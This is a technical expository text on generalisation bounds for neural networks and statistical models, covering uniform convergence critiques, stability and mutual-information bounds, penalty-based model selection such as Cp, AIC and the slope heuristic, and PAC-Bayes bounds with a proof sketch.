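The experiment rules out useful values for any complexity term that is the same for true and random labels. The gap on random labels is about 90 percentage points, so a valid term must be at least about 0.9 there, and hence also for the true labels. This covers three groups of bounds:

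- Counting with equal shares and VC dimension, when we apply them to the whole class of networks.
- The Rademacher complexity of the whole class, which these networks push close to its maximum.
- Uniform stability, which takes the worst case over all training sets, including randomly labelled ones. Since γ is an upper limit on the average gap, γ must be about 0.9 for these training procedures.

This argument doesn't apply to every bound. Terms that depend on the trained weights can differ between the two tasks, as the spectral complexity in the previous section did. So can the terms of an Occam's razor bound with unequal shares. The argument also doesn't apply to stability averaged over the true distribution, or to bounds for a smaller class that excludes the memorising networks. The experiment doesn't show that any bound is false, since an error bound above 100% is still valid.

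*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels count against a popular defence of the classical theory, which held that gradient descent only ever returns networks from some simple subset. If every network that training can return were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels, so random labels would have given a high training error. The networks returned for samples from one natural distribution could still form a small enough class.

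### The smallest class that training reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how the two spectral-norm bounds of 2017 change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting point as n increased. Ten times as much data cut the error by nearly two thirds and raised the bounds about fivefold. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

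They then asked whether any uniform bound could do better. With the distribution, the training procedure and its random choices fixed, each sample S gives one model h(S). They set aside some unusual samples with a total probability of at most δ, and the class contained only the models trained on the remaining samples. The class cannot be smaller, because training on a remaining sample could then return a model that the bound doesn't cover. The tightest uniform bound is the largest absolute difference between the true error of any model in the class and its error on any remaining sample, including samples on which that model was not trained.

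"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" uses a linear classifier as its main example. Each of the n training examples has a label y of +1 or −1, a signal and D coordinates of noise. The signal is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is normally distributed with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero and take one gradient step per example, which sets the signal weights to 2n·u and the noise weights to the sum of y times the noise over all training examples.

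1. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct answer. The new noise is almost unrelated to the training noise and contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/D). For D = 1,000n this is about 1, and the true error is about 0.004%.
2. On a training example, the noise weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32 towards the correct answer. The total is 36, and training error is zero.
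3. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels. Each example's own noise contributes −32 and the total is −28, so the model gets every reversed example wrong.
4. The noise distribution is symmetric, so reversed samples have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones.
5. Each model has its own bad sample, but we may set aside only one collection of samples for all models together. For δ up to 1/4, however we choose that collection, some sample S remains whose reversed version also remains, and h(S) has a tiny true error but a 100% error on the reversed sample.

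If ε is the true error of h(S), this pairing alone makes the uniform bound at least 1 − ε, although the actual gap is at most ε. A standard bound based on the length of the weights also fails here, because its complexity term, 2 × weight length × input length / (margin × √n), is about 1.9 at every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. With 4,000 to 65,000 training examples, the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new points had the same distribution as the originals, yet the network misclassified all of them. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small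 distortions near the training points. These distortions rarely affect new data, but they make uniform bounds loose.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this result is consistent with classical theory, which holds that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification. The two are compatible because a uniform bound can still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

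### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

The argument needs a two-sided bound, as Nagarajan and Kolter state. An upper bound on true error only has to rule out models whose error on the sample is lower than their true error, whereas the error of h(S) on the reversed sample is far higher than its true error. In the linear example, every model in the smallest class can have a true error of at most ε, so true error never exceeds training error by more than ε. But we only know this because we already know the true errors. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) points out that, in general, one-sided uniform convergence always follows once we have shown that the learner succeeds, so the dispute is partly about which is proved first.

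The same paper proposes avoiding the circularity by bounding only the models with zero training error on the given sample. This excludes the harmful pairing of h(S) with the reversed sample, because h(S) gets every point in that sample wrong. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) reports that, in at least one noisy linear regression problem, a bound restricted in this way can prove that the smallest-norm solution approaches the best achievable error, while bounds over all models cannot. It extends the result to other low-norm solutions that fit the data exactly. These theorems cover only linear regression, and nobody has yet turned them into certificates for deep networks.

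In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) study the spheres using very wide ReLU networks trained on squared error. They show that the output at a moved point equals the output at the original training point multiplied by the ratio of the radii, plus a shift. The shift depends on the training data and on the output bias, a constant that the last layer adds. Without this bias the shift is zero, so the output keeps its sign and the network always misclassifies the moved point. With a large enough bias, or enough training examples, the network classifies the moved points correctly. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure arises from this dataset and because the network relies more on angles than on distances. This weakens the spheres as evidence about networks in general, but the theorem for linear classifiers still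 holds.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the uniform bound to a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the model. Averaged over samples, the model's gap splits exactly into three parts:

gap of model = (true error of model − true error of surrogate) + gap of surrogate + (training error of surrogate − training error of model).

In one of Negrea and colleagues' examples, each input has 100 bits and is labelled by whether at most half of them are 1. The learner is right on every input except the opposites of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped. With 50,000 examples its true error is negligible, but it gets a whole sample of opposites wrong, so the uniform bound fails as before. The surrogate redraws the first 30 bits of each training input at random for every prediction. This leaves the average true error unchanged and cuts the error on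 the opposites from 100% to about one in a billion. A uniform bound now works for the surrogate, and their formula limits the original learner's average gap to about 0.06 percentage points. They could calculate the formula's other two parts, which are differences between the learner and the surrogate, because they had designed the learner. For a trained network, one must bound each difference separately.

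*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) considers bounds of the form constant/marginᵖ that must hold for both a certain linear problem and a companion problem. With probability close to one half, such a bound stays above a fixed constant, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin. The bound is loose because it must also cover the companion problem's distribution.

### Tightness for every learner and every distribution

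Gastpar and colleagues generalise this last point beyond uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all distributions. They ask whether a bound that depends only on the training sample and the returned model can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. They call a setting overparameterised when the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn reliably across a given collection of distributions, which is the case whenever the VC dimension is much larger than the sample size.

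One theorem shows that if the VC dimension is d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of true error from the sample and the model is off by at least about 1/8 in many cases. The proof compares two learners on d points that the class can label in every way, with the true labelling chosen at random and the sample drawn from these points.

- One learner happens to favour the true labelling and returns it, with zero true error.
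- The other picks at random among all labellings that fit the sample. On the points it has not seen it can only guess, so its true error is at least about 25%.

Given the sample, the true labelling is also equally likely to be any of those that fit. The sample and the returned model therefore have the same joint distribution for both learners, and so does any estimate based on them. Such an estimate must be off by at least 1/8 for one of the learners about half the time. Gastpar and colleagues add that the setting can be quite ordinary, such as training on half of a set of natural images, with no assumption about how labels relate to images.

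Bounds can be loose even when the learning algorithm is known. The paper's second result shows a trade-off: if an algorithm learns a suitable family of problems well, no bound on its error is tight for all distributions. In one family with 11 classes, any two different rules agree on only 1/11 of the inputs, so the true error is always either 0 or 10/11. For a learner that favours part of this family, every estimate of the true error is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, compared with a 0.5 probability of being wrong when guessing between the two values at random.

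Gastpar and colleagues suggest two ways around their theorem. One is to specify the distributions for which a bound is tight, and the other is to assume something about the algorithm that prevents it from learning the families in the theorem. They also concede that uniform tightness may matter little to someone who can check how tight a bound is for one trained model. If a valid bound certifies an error of at most 5%, that guarantee holds regardless of how the bound performs on other problems. The theorem implies that the same bound must be loose for many other learners and distributions, including some where the model is just as good. It does not apply to held-out error, which uses fresh examples in addition to the training sample and the model.

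### Stability of the training procedure

Stability bounds depend on how much the learning algorithm's output changes when one training example is replaced with a fresh one and the model is retrained. The retrained model has not seen the removed example. Averaged over samples, its loss on that example is therefore the true error, while the original model's loss on it is the training error. If the two losses never differ by more than γ, the average gap between true error and training error is at most γ, however many weights the model has.

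Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer showed in 2016 that, for gradient descent on smooth convex losses, γ is at most (2L²/n) times the sum of the step sizes, where L limits how quickly the loss can change with the weights. With L = 1, steps of 0.01 and 50,000 examples used one at a time, this bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. Neural network losses are not convex, and Zhang and colleagues describe the corresponding non-convex result as pessimistic because it allows only very few passes.

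On-average stability replaces the worst case with an average over training samples and test examples from the true distribution, so it can differ between true and random labels. But it limits only the average gap over all possible samples. An average gap of 1 point could include a gap of 20 points on one sample in twenty. Bounding the gap for the sample in hand needs a further argument, usually that no single example affects the gap much. The average also depends on a distribution we do not know. Still, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that sufficiently stable algorithms do have tight bounds, while certain preferences that make an algorithm unstable rule out such bounds.

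*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) computes stability instead of deriving it from assumptions about the loss. It uses Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks an interval for every weight throughout training. The intervals provably contain every value the weights could take if someone replaced up to k training examples. Passing a test example through the network with these interval weights gives an upper limit on how much those replacements could change its loss.

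This limit describes only the observed sample, and the average gap depends on other samples too. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore take the largest stability value over all possible samples, after multiplying each by e^(−βk), where k is the number of examples in which it differs from the observed sample. They call the result B and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average gap ≤ B · exp( β·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8 ).

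With β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for every sample size. A few certified training runs are enough to bound B.

The method was tested on small networks for a two-dimensional toy problem and for MNIST, and on classifiers trained on top of ResNet-18 and language models such as Gemma and Llama. Its bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound stability bounds and competitive with numerical approximations that carry no guarantee, one of which consistently fell below the true gap. The intervals widen with depth and training time, so the bounds can become vacuous for deeper networks.

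The method has two drawbacks as a replacement for held-out error. First, its main theorem bounds only the average gap, and the version that bounds a particular model's gap multiplies a stability constant by about √(2n·ln(1/δ)), or 122 for 2,500 examples at δ = 0.05. Second, the practical form of the tighter, on-average version needs an independent labelled sample to estimate the typical change in loss, and that sample could be used to measure held-out error directly. The uniform version doesn't need this sample, but it uses the worst point in the whole input space, which usually lies far from any real data.

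### Information about the sample in the weights

Information-theoretic bounds replace the worst-case change with a measure of how much the trained weights reveal about the training sample. This measure is the mutual information I, which is zero if the weights are independent of the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, a 2017 result by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky gives

average gap ≤ √( I / (2n) ).

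The mutual-information bound limits the gap between training and test error, averaged over training samples, to √(I/2n), where n is the number of examples and I is the mutual information between the sample and the trained weights. If training can return only |H| models, I is at most ln|H|, and the bound is at most the counting bound without its δ term. With 50,000 examples, an I of 1,000 (in natural logarithms) gives a bound of 0.1. When inputs are continuous and training involves no randomness, the weights can identify the sample exactly, and I is then infinite.

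Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou removed the infinity in 2020 by doubling the sample. Draw 2n examples in n pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into training. The conditional mutual information is the amount that the weights reveal about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all 2n examples. It can't exceed n·ln 2, because there are only n tosses to reveal, and for losses between 0 and 1

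average gap ≤ √( 2 × conditional mutual information / n ).

If the weights reveal every toss, the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous. If they reveal 1% of the maximum, it is 0.12.

Estimating this quantity requires 2n labelled examples and usually many training runs, since it averages over the examples, the tosses and the randomness of training. The n examples left out of each run could be used to measure held-out error directly, without a bound. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) states that information-theoretic bounds are often vacuous in realistic settings, need modified training algorithms or are difficult to compute. Its version leaves out a single example instead of one from every pair. Gastpar and colleagues regard these bounds as the right kind, because they depend on both the algorithm and the distribution. But they note that the versions that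 can be evaluated tightly do not show which properties of the algorithm and the data made learning succeed, so they consider such a bound about as useful as a validation set.

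## Penalties rescaled to fit the data

The bounds discussed so far are loose largely because they must hold for every learner and every distribution. Someone who only wants to choose between models can give up that generality, keep the form of the bound (training error plus a term that grows with complexity), and shrink the term until it matches what they observe. The result is no longer a guarantee, so only experiments can show whether it works as an estimate or as a way to rank models.

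### Vapnik's rule without its logarithm

Structural risk minimisation is Vapnik's method for choosing how complex a model should be. Before seeing the data, we fix a sequence of model classes, each containing the one before, such as polynomials of increasing degree. We train one model in each class, add that class's complexity term to its training error, and keep the model with the lowest sum. If the term comes from a valid bound and we divide the allowed failure probability δ among the classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the lowest sum is an upper bound on the chosen model's true error.

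Guaranteed risk minimisation is a version of this method for classes with a known VC dimension d. With n training examples, its penalty is

A·(1 + √(1 + training error/A)), where A = d·(ln(2n/d) + 1)/n.

The penalty equals 2A when training error is zero, and grows roughly as √(A × training error) when training error is much larger than A. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, found that the logarithmic factor made the rule uncompetitive, so they dropped it, leaving A = d/n, and used this version in all their experiments. The table compares the penalties for d = 100, n = 2,000 and a training error of 0.2. The top row uses Vapnik's uniform bound, whose penalty is 2·√((d·(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ))/n).

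| Penalty | Value | Training error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bound, δ = 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Rule with the logarithm | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Rule without the logarithm | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Only the last sum is below 0.5, the error of random guessing between two classes, and no theorem guarantees that the true error stays below that sum. Anyone who needs a guarantee can still apply the uniform bound to the model that the trimmed rule selects. Accounting for the choice among 2,000 values of d raises the uniform bound's penalty only from 0.97 to 0.98, but the bound is still vacuous.

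### The intervals experiment

Kearns and colleagues tested the trimmed rule on a problem where they could calculate the true error exactly. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true labelling divides this range into 100 equal segments with alternating labels, and noise flips each example's label with probability 0.2. Class d contains the functions that switch label at most d times, and its VC dimension is about d. Finding the exact model with the lowest training error is too hard for most classes, but they had a fast exact algorithm for this one, so an imperfect search could not distort the results.

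They compared three ways of choosing d, using up to 3,000 examples and averaging over ten runs:

- The trimmed version of guaranteed risk minimisation.
- A minimum description length rule, which picks the d that needs the fewest bits to write down the function and its mistakes on the sample.
- Hold-out, which trains on 90% of the examples and picks the d with the lowest error on the other 10%.

No method was best at every sample size. Below about 1,000 examples, the description length rule had the lowest true error, followed by hold-out and then the trimmed rule. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples, the order reversed, and the error of the description length rule stayed near 20%. Above about 2,500, its error fell quickly and all three methods performed about equally well, with hold-out slightly behind.

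The number of switches each rule chose, d, explains these results. The trimmed rule chose too few on small samples, about 40 with 500 examples, and reached the correct 100 with about 1,500 examples. The description length rule chose enough switches to reproduce every noisy label, about 200 with 500 examples and 650 with 2,000. On a very small sample, choosing too many switches did less harm than choosing too few.

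Because the trimmed rule was too cautious on small samples, Kearns and colleagues multiplied its penalty by 0.5. This lowered true error on small samples, but on larger samples the rule fitted noise, and it took longer to return to 100 switches than the description length rule had. Replacing d with a fixed fraction of d had a similar effect. Increasing the penalty in the description length rule made it too cautious. In this problem, the suitable constant depends on the sample size, even though the target and the noise stay the same.

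### Why no fixed penalty works everywhere

Kearns and colleagues then proved that tuning cannot solve this in general. They define a penalty-based rule as one that picks the d with the lowest score G(training error, d/n), where G increases with both quantities. For any sample size n, they construct two problems. Hold-out can succeed on both, but every penalty-based rule does badly on at least one, where its true error exceeds the best available by a constant that does not shrink as n grows.

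The noise problem illustrates the construction with 100,000 examples. The correct answer is always "no", but noise flips 40% of the labels. The classes are again the interval functions, and the best choice is d = 0. Training error still falls from 40% as d grows, and reaches zero at about 48,000 switches.

In the parity problem, each input is a long string of bits, and the label depends on whether the first 50,000 bits contain an odd number of 1s. Class d contains all odd-or-even rules that use only the first d bits. Any two different rules disagree on half of all strings, so below d = 50,000 every rule in the class is wrong on half of them. A special input, on which all the rules agree, makes up 40% of the examples, which lowers the true error of the wrong rules to 30%. At d = 50,000, the roughly 60,000 ordinary examples are enough to identify the correct rule, and both training error and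 true error drop to zero.

1. Suppose a penalty-based rule succeeds on the parity problem by choosing d = 50,000. Its score for zero training error at d/n = 0.5 must then be lower than its score at any smaller d.
2. In the noise problem, training error also reaches zero by d = 50,000, so that option has the same low score.
3. For small d, training error in the noise problem is between 40% and 30%, while in the parity problem it is at most about 30%. The scores in the noise problem are therefore at least as high as those that lost in the parity problem.
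4. The rule must therefore choose a model for the noise problem with a training error below 30%. Such a model answers "yes" on at least 10% of the examples, and is wrong every time, so its true error is about 10% or more instead of zero.

Hold-out with 10,000 examples avoids this, because fresh labels show which model has fitted noise. In the parity problem, it trains on about 54,000 ordinary examples, still enough to identify the rule. If it withheld 20,000, only about 48,000 ordinary examples would remain, too few to identify a rule over 50,000 bits, and hold-out would fail too. Kearns and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. They prove that, apart from this risk, hold-out does nearly as well as practically any other selection method would on the reduced training set. The extra error is of order √(ln(n/δ)/h), where h is the number of withheld examples.

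Parities also show that rescaling can push a figure below the true error. Suppose the label depends on more than 20 bits, and the class contains the million or so parities of the first 20. Each has a true error of 50%, but on 2,000 examples the lowest training error among them is typically about 44.5%. The trimmed rule adds 7.7 points, giving 52.3%. The halved penalty gives 48.4%, which is below the true error.

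### Measuring the VC dimension by experiment

Another way to shrink the penalty is to replace the theoretical d with a measured value. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, start from a theoretical curve. It describes how large the difference between a model's error rates on two samples can be, for the model in the class that makes this difference largest. The curve falls as the samples grow, and falls later if d is larger. The measurement works as follows:

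1. Generate two labelled samples of the same size.
2. Find the model whose error rates on them differ most. One can do this by flipping the labels in one sample and training on both together, since a model that fits the mixture is wrong on the first sample and right on the second.
3. Repeat this for several sample sizes and record the average difference at each.
4. Choose the d whose theoretical curve fits these measurements best. This is the effective VC dimension.

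For linear classifiers, the curve fitted well across various input distributions, but the measurement is noisy. *Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* attributes the noise to variability in the random samples and looks for a better choice of experiments.

A bound that uses a measured d is no longer a guarantee, because the measurement has its own error. If the search in step 2 misses the best model, both the difference and d come out too small. Large neural networks have the opposite problem. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit 50,000 images with random labels, so they could presumably also fit a mixture with half its labels flipped. The difference would then be close to 1 at every size up to 25,000 images per sample, which would leave no falling curve to fit, and any d consistent with the data would make the penalty vacuous.

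*On the Effective VC Dimension* (Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik, 1994) uses the same name for a different quantity, which depends on the data and the training algorithm. Its bounds are real guarantees, but they apply to transductive learning, where the learner already has the inputs it must label.

### Penalties computed from the training labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random signs, and it can also serve as a penalty. Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, computes it with two extra training runs per class. He flips each training label with probability one half, trains once on the resulting labels and once on their opposites, and takes the larger of the two correlations with the random signs.

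Lozano repeated the intervals experiment with up to 2,000 examples. His rule had a lower true error than the trimmed Vapnik rule up to about 1,300 examples and matched it beyond that. It performed about as well as hold-out below 900 examples and better above that. With 1,000 examples it already chose about 100 switches, while the trimmed rule chose fewer. The theorem about the two problems does not apply to Lozano's rule, because its penalty depends on more than training error and d/n.

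Lozano's penalty also lacks the guarantee, because it adds the complexity only once, while the Rademacher bound adds it twice. Arlot and Massart note in *Data-driven Calibration of Penalties for Least-Squares Regression* (2008) that the theory covers only the doubled penalty, and that the factor of two is necessary in general.

In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi show how to use such penalties and keep a guarantee. Their theorem applies to any error estimate that rarely falls far below the true error, whether it comes from held-out examples or from the training data alone. For the k-th class in the sequence, they add a small term, √(ln k / m), to the estimate, where m measures how reliable the estimate is. If we choose the class with the lowest sum, that sum still rarely falls far below the chosen model's true error.

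The maximal discrepancy penalty splits the training set in half and finds the model in the class whose error differs most between the halves, by flipping labels and retraining. Another version averages over many random flips and includes a factor of two. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem adds a margin of about 16 percentage points for the maximal discrepancy penalty and 10 for the averaged version, in addition to the term for the number of classes. With 50,000 examples, the margins are about 3 and 2 points. The total correction is therefore modest on large samples if the penalty itself is small, which rules out networks that can fit any labels.

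Lugosi and Wegkamp reduce the penalty further by measuring the complexity of only the part of each class with low training error. A model that fits the sample badly will not be chosen, so its ability to fit random signs should not count. They prove that this improves on penalties based on the whole class.

### Correcting the average gap

Statisticians have long corrected training error by adding an estimate of the average generalisation gap, rather than starting from an upper bound on the gap. For linear regression, we can derive the average gap exactly.

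We have n fixed inputs, and each response is an unknown mean plus independent noise with variance σ². We fit a model with d coefficients by least squares. The n responses form a single point in n-dimensional space, and the fit projects this point onto a d-dimensional subspace. The noise has an average squared length of σ² along each of n perpendicular directions.

1. The fit absorbs the noise along d directions. The noise left in the training residuals has an average squared length of (n − d)σ².
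2. Now draw new responses at the same inputs. Their noise contributes nσ² to the squared error of the fitted model. The old noise that the fit absorbed is also an error now, and it contributes another dσ².
3. If the model cannot represent the true means, the shortfall adds the same amount to both totals and cancels in the difference.

Dividing by n gives

average gap = σ²(1 + d/n) − σ²(1 − d/n) = 2σ²d/n.

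With n = 100 examples, d = 10 coefficients, noise variance σ² = 1 and a model that can represent the true means, the average training error is 0.9 and the average error on new responses is 1.1. Mallows' Cp adds this difference, 2σ²d/n, to training error, using an estimate of σ². The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, makes the same kind of correction by adding d/n to the average negative log-likelihood, and the correction is accurate when n is large compared with d. For normal noise of known variance, AIC and Cp select the same model.

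Bradley Efron's covariance penalty extends the correction to any fitting procedure. Under squared error, the average gap at the same inputs is

(2/n) × the sum over examples of cov(response, fitted value).

This follows because an old and a new response at the same input have the same mean and variance, but only the old one influenced the fit. When we expand the squared error, the covariance with the fitted value therefore appears only in the term for the old response. For least squares the covariances add up to dσ², which gives Cp again.

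All of these are estimates, with no margin for an unlucky sample. In the example above, the training error plus 0.2 is below the fitted model's true error in about half of all samples. The corrections are also much smaller than those from uniform bounds, because they are proportional to d/n rather than √(d/n). At d/n = 0.01, they are ten times smaller, before constants.

A smaller correction isn't always better for choosing models. VC theory also gives a bound for regression, and its practical form, with the constants set to 1, multiplies training error by

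1 / (1 − √(p − p·ln p + ln n/(2n))), where p = d/n.

For 100 examples and ten coefficients, the factor is about 2.5. In the example, multiplying the average training error of 0.9 by this factor gives 2.2, twice the actual average error. But comparing models requires only that the estimates rank them correctly, and a heavier penalty can protect against choosing too many coefficients. Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, report that selection by VC bounds outperformed AIC on all their data sets. VC selection performed about as well as BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, which replaces the 2 in 2σ²d/n with ln n.

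Their study responds to a 2001 book by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, who had concluded that the VC method selects models poorly and that AIC predicts better. Cherkassky and Ma obtained different results on the same data. They attribute the disagreement to the book's loose application of the VC method, and stress that the comparison depends on an accurate value of the VC dimension. Nearest-neighbour regression has no obvious VC dimension, so they had to propose a new estimate of it.

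### The slope heuristic

Cp requires the noise variance σ², which we rarely know. AIC does not, but Arlot and Massart point out that on small samples the best penalty multiplier can be quite different from the one its large-sample theory gives. Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart found a way to estimate the best multiplier from the training errors.

Suppose the penalty is C·d/n and we don't know the right C. From the derivation above, the average training error is a shortfall term, which shrinks as d grows, plus σ²(1 − d/n). Adding the penalty gives

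shortfall + σ² + (C − σ²)·d/n.

For large d the shortfall is nearly constant, so the last term determines how the sum changes with d. If C is below σ², the sum keeps falling as d grows, and the rule selects one of the largest models available. If C is above σ², the sum eventually rises, and the rule selects a model of moderate size. The smallest penalty that prevents the rule from selecting one of the largest models is therefore σ²d/n, and the best penalty is twice that, 2σ²d/n.

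Arlot (2019), in *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics*, describes two ways to use this relation. One is to increase C from zero and find the value at which the dimension of the selected model suddenly drops. The other is to plot training error against d for the largest models, where the error should fall along a straight line with slope −σ²/n. Either way gives an estimate of σ², and we then select a model with twice the minimal penalty. This requires training each model only once, whereas V-fold cross-validation trains each model V times, holding out a different subset each time.

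The factor of two has a more general explanation. Because the fitted model has adapted to the sample, its training error is lower than that of the best model in its class, and its true error is higher. In many regression problems these two differences are about equal. The ideal penalty is their sum, so it is about twice the first difference, which is just enough to offset the advantage larger models have in training error. Arlot and Massart prove a version of this for regression with piecewise constant functions, without assuming normal noise or a constant noise level.

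For normal noise and least squares, Arlot proves that the selected dimension is at least 9n/10 when C is slightly below σ² and at most n/10 when C is slightly above it. Near C = 2σ², the selected model's error is close to the lowest in the collection. The theorem requires at least about 71,500 examples, and its probability of failure grows with the number of models. Like hold-out theorems for model selection, it guarantees a good choice but does not bound the chosen model's error. *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection* (Massart and Rivoirard, 2025) studies such abrupt changes further in a simplified setting.

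The ratio of two between the best penalty and the minimal one depends on the fit being a projection. Many other linear methods, such as ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, shrink the fitted values instead of projecting them. The minimal penalty is then more than half the best one, and Arlot describes a modified procedure that calculates the two separately.

### Why Cp does not carry over to deep networks

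The formula 2σ²d/n assumes that each of the d coefficients fits a separate direction of the noise, which is impossible when d exceeds the number of examples n. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had about 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, so the formula gives a gap of 66σ². If a model fits every training response exactly, the covariance between each response and its fitted value is σ², so the gap under squared error at the same inputs is 2σ² regardless of the number of weights. Counting weights therefore overstates the gap by a factor of 33.

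Using the covariance instead of the weight count corrects this, but a more serious problem is that the derivation compares old and new responses at the training inputs, whereas a network has to work on new inputs. If the labels contain no noise, σ² is zero, and the corrected training error of a network that fits its training data perfectly is also zero. Yet Inception's test error on the true CIFAR-10 labels was 14.3%. The difference between training inputs and new inputs matters even in linear regression. With 100 examples, 50 coefficients and σ² = 1, the average error on new responses is 1.5 at the training inputs but about 2.0 at new inputs from a normal distribution.

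The other corrections in this family have similar problems. AIC's theory needs many examples per parameter and a unique best parameter setting, but a network has many settings that compute the same function. The slope heuristic needs training error to keep falling with model size, so it has no slope or jump to find if every network in the comparison reaches zero training error. One can still estimate the covariances for a network by perturbing the labels slightly and retraining many times, but this takes far more computation than using a held-out set, which needs one training run and measures error on new inputs.

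## Complexity as distance from a prior: PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds keep the guarantee that the previous section's rescaled penalties give up in order to be small. Their complexity term depends on how far training moved from a prior chosen in advance. They extend the Occam's razor bound, which gives each model in a list a share of the confidence parameter before anyone sees the data. PAC-Bayes bounds also work for continuous families, such as all possible weights of a network. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson began this line of work in 1997, and David McAllester followed in 1998.

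### Randomised predictors, priors and posteriors

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised predictor, which draws a new model from a distribution Q every time it makes a prediction. Its true error is the average true error of the models drawn from Q, and its training error is their average training error. For a neural network, Q is usually a normal distribution over the weights, so each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value.

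Q is the posterior, and we may choose it after seeing the data. The prior P is a distribution over the same models that we fix without looking at the certifying data, the examples on which we compute the bound. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average, over models h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

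Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over a million models. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, as in the Occam's razor bound. If a thousand models fit the data equally well and Q spreads evenly over them, the divergence is only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so the bound is lower than if Q picked one of the thousand. Seldin compares a VC bound to a buffet, where guests pay a fixed price, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant, where they pay for the dishes they took, because the VC complexity term depends on the whole model class and the PAC-Bayes term depends on Q.

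For normal distributions, the divergence is a sum over the weights. A weight with prior mean w₀ and standard deviation σ, and posterior mean w and standard deviation s, contributes

½ · [ (w − w₀)²/σ² + s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) ].

Moving the mean of a weight's Gaussian distribution by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the KL divergence from the prior. Shrinking the standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8, and fixing the weight at an exact value makes the divergence infinite, which is why the predictor has to be random. In a network with 471,000 weights, shrinking every standard deviation to a tenth would add about 850,000, far too much for a data set of 60,000 examples. A useful bound therefore requires a network that still works when most of its weights are about as noisy as the prior.

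### The theorem and its proof

For any prior P and any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The small kl on the left is the binary KL divergence between two error rates, which we used for held-out error. John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved this form in 2001, and Andreas Maurer later improved the logarithm. Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², the theorem implies a looser version that we can solve directly:

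true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

If Q equals P, the KL divergence is zero and only the small term ln(2√n/δ) remains, because the data had no influence on the predictor.

Seldin's proof starts from the quantity f(h) = n·kl(training error of h ‖ true error of h), which is large when the training error of model h is far from its true error.

1. The change-of-measure inequality holds for any f, P and Q: the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. To derive it, write f as ln(Q/P) + ln(e^f·P/Q). Under Q, the first part averages to KL(Q‖P). The average of the second part is at most the logarithm of the average of e^f·P/Q, and that average equals the average of e^f under P.
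2. The prior average of e^f does not depend on Q, so we only have to control this one number.
3. For a single fixed model, a concentration inequality shows that e^f averages at most 2√n over samples. Because P does not depend on the sample, we may swap the order of averaging, so the prior average of e^f also has a mean of at most 2√n.
4. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average is therefore at most 2√n/δ.
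5. Substituting this into the first step limits the average of n·kl under Q. The kl between the two average errors is no larger than the average kl, and dividing by n gives the theorem.

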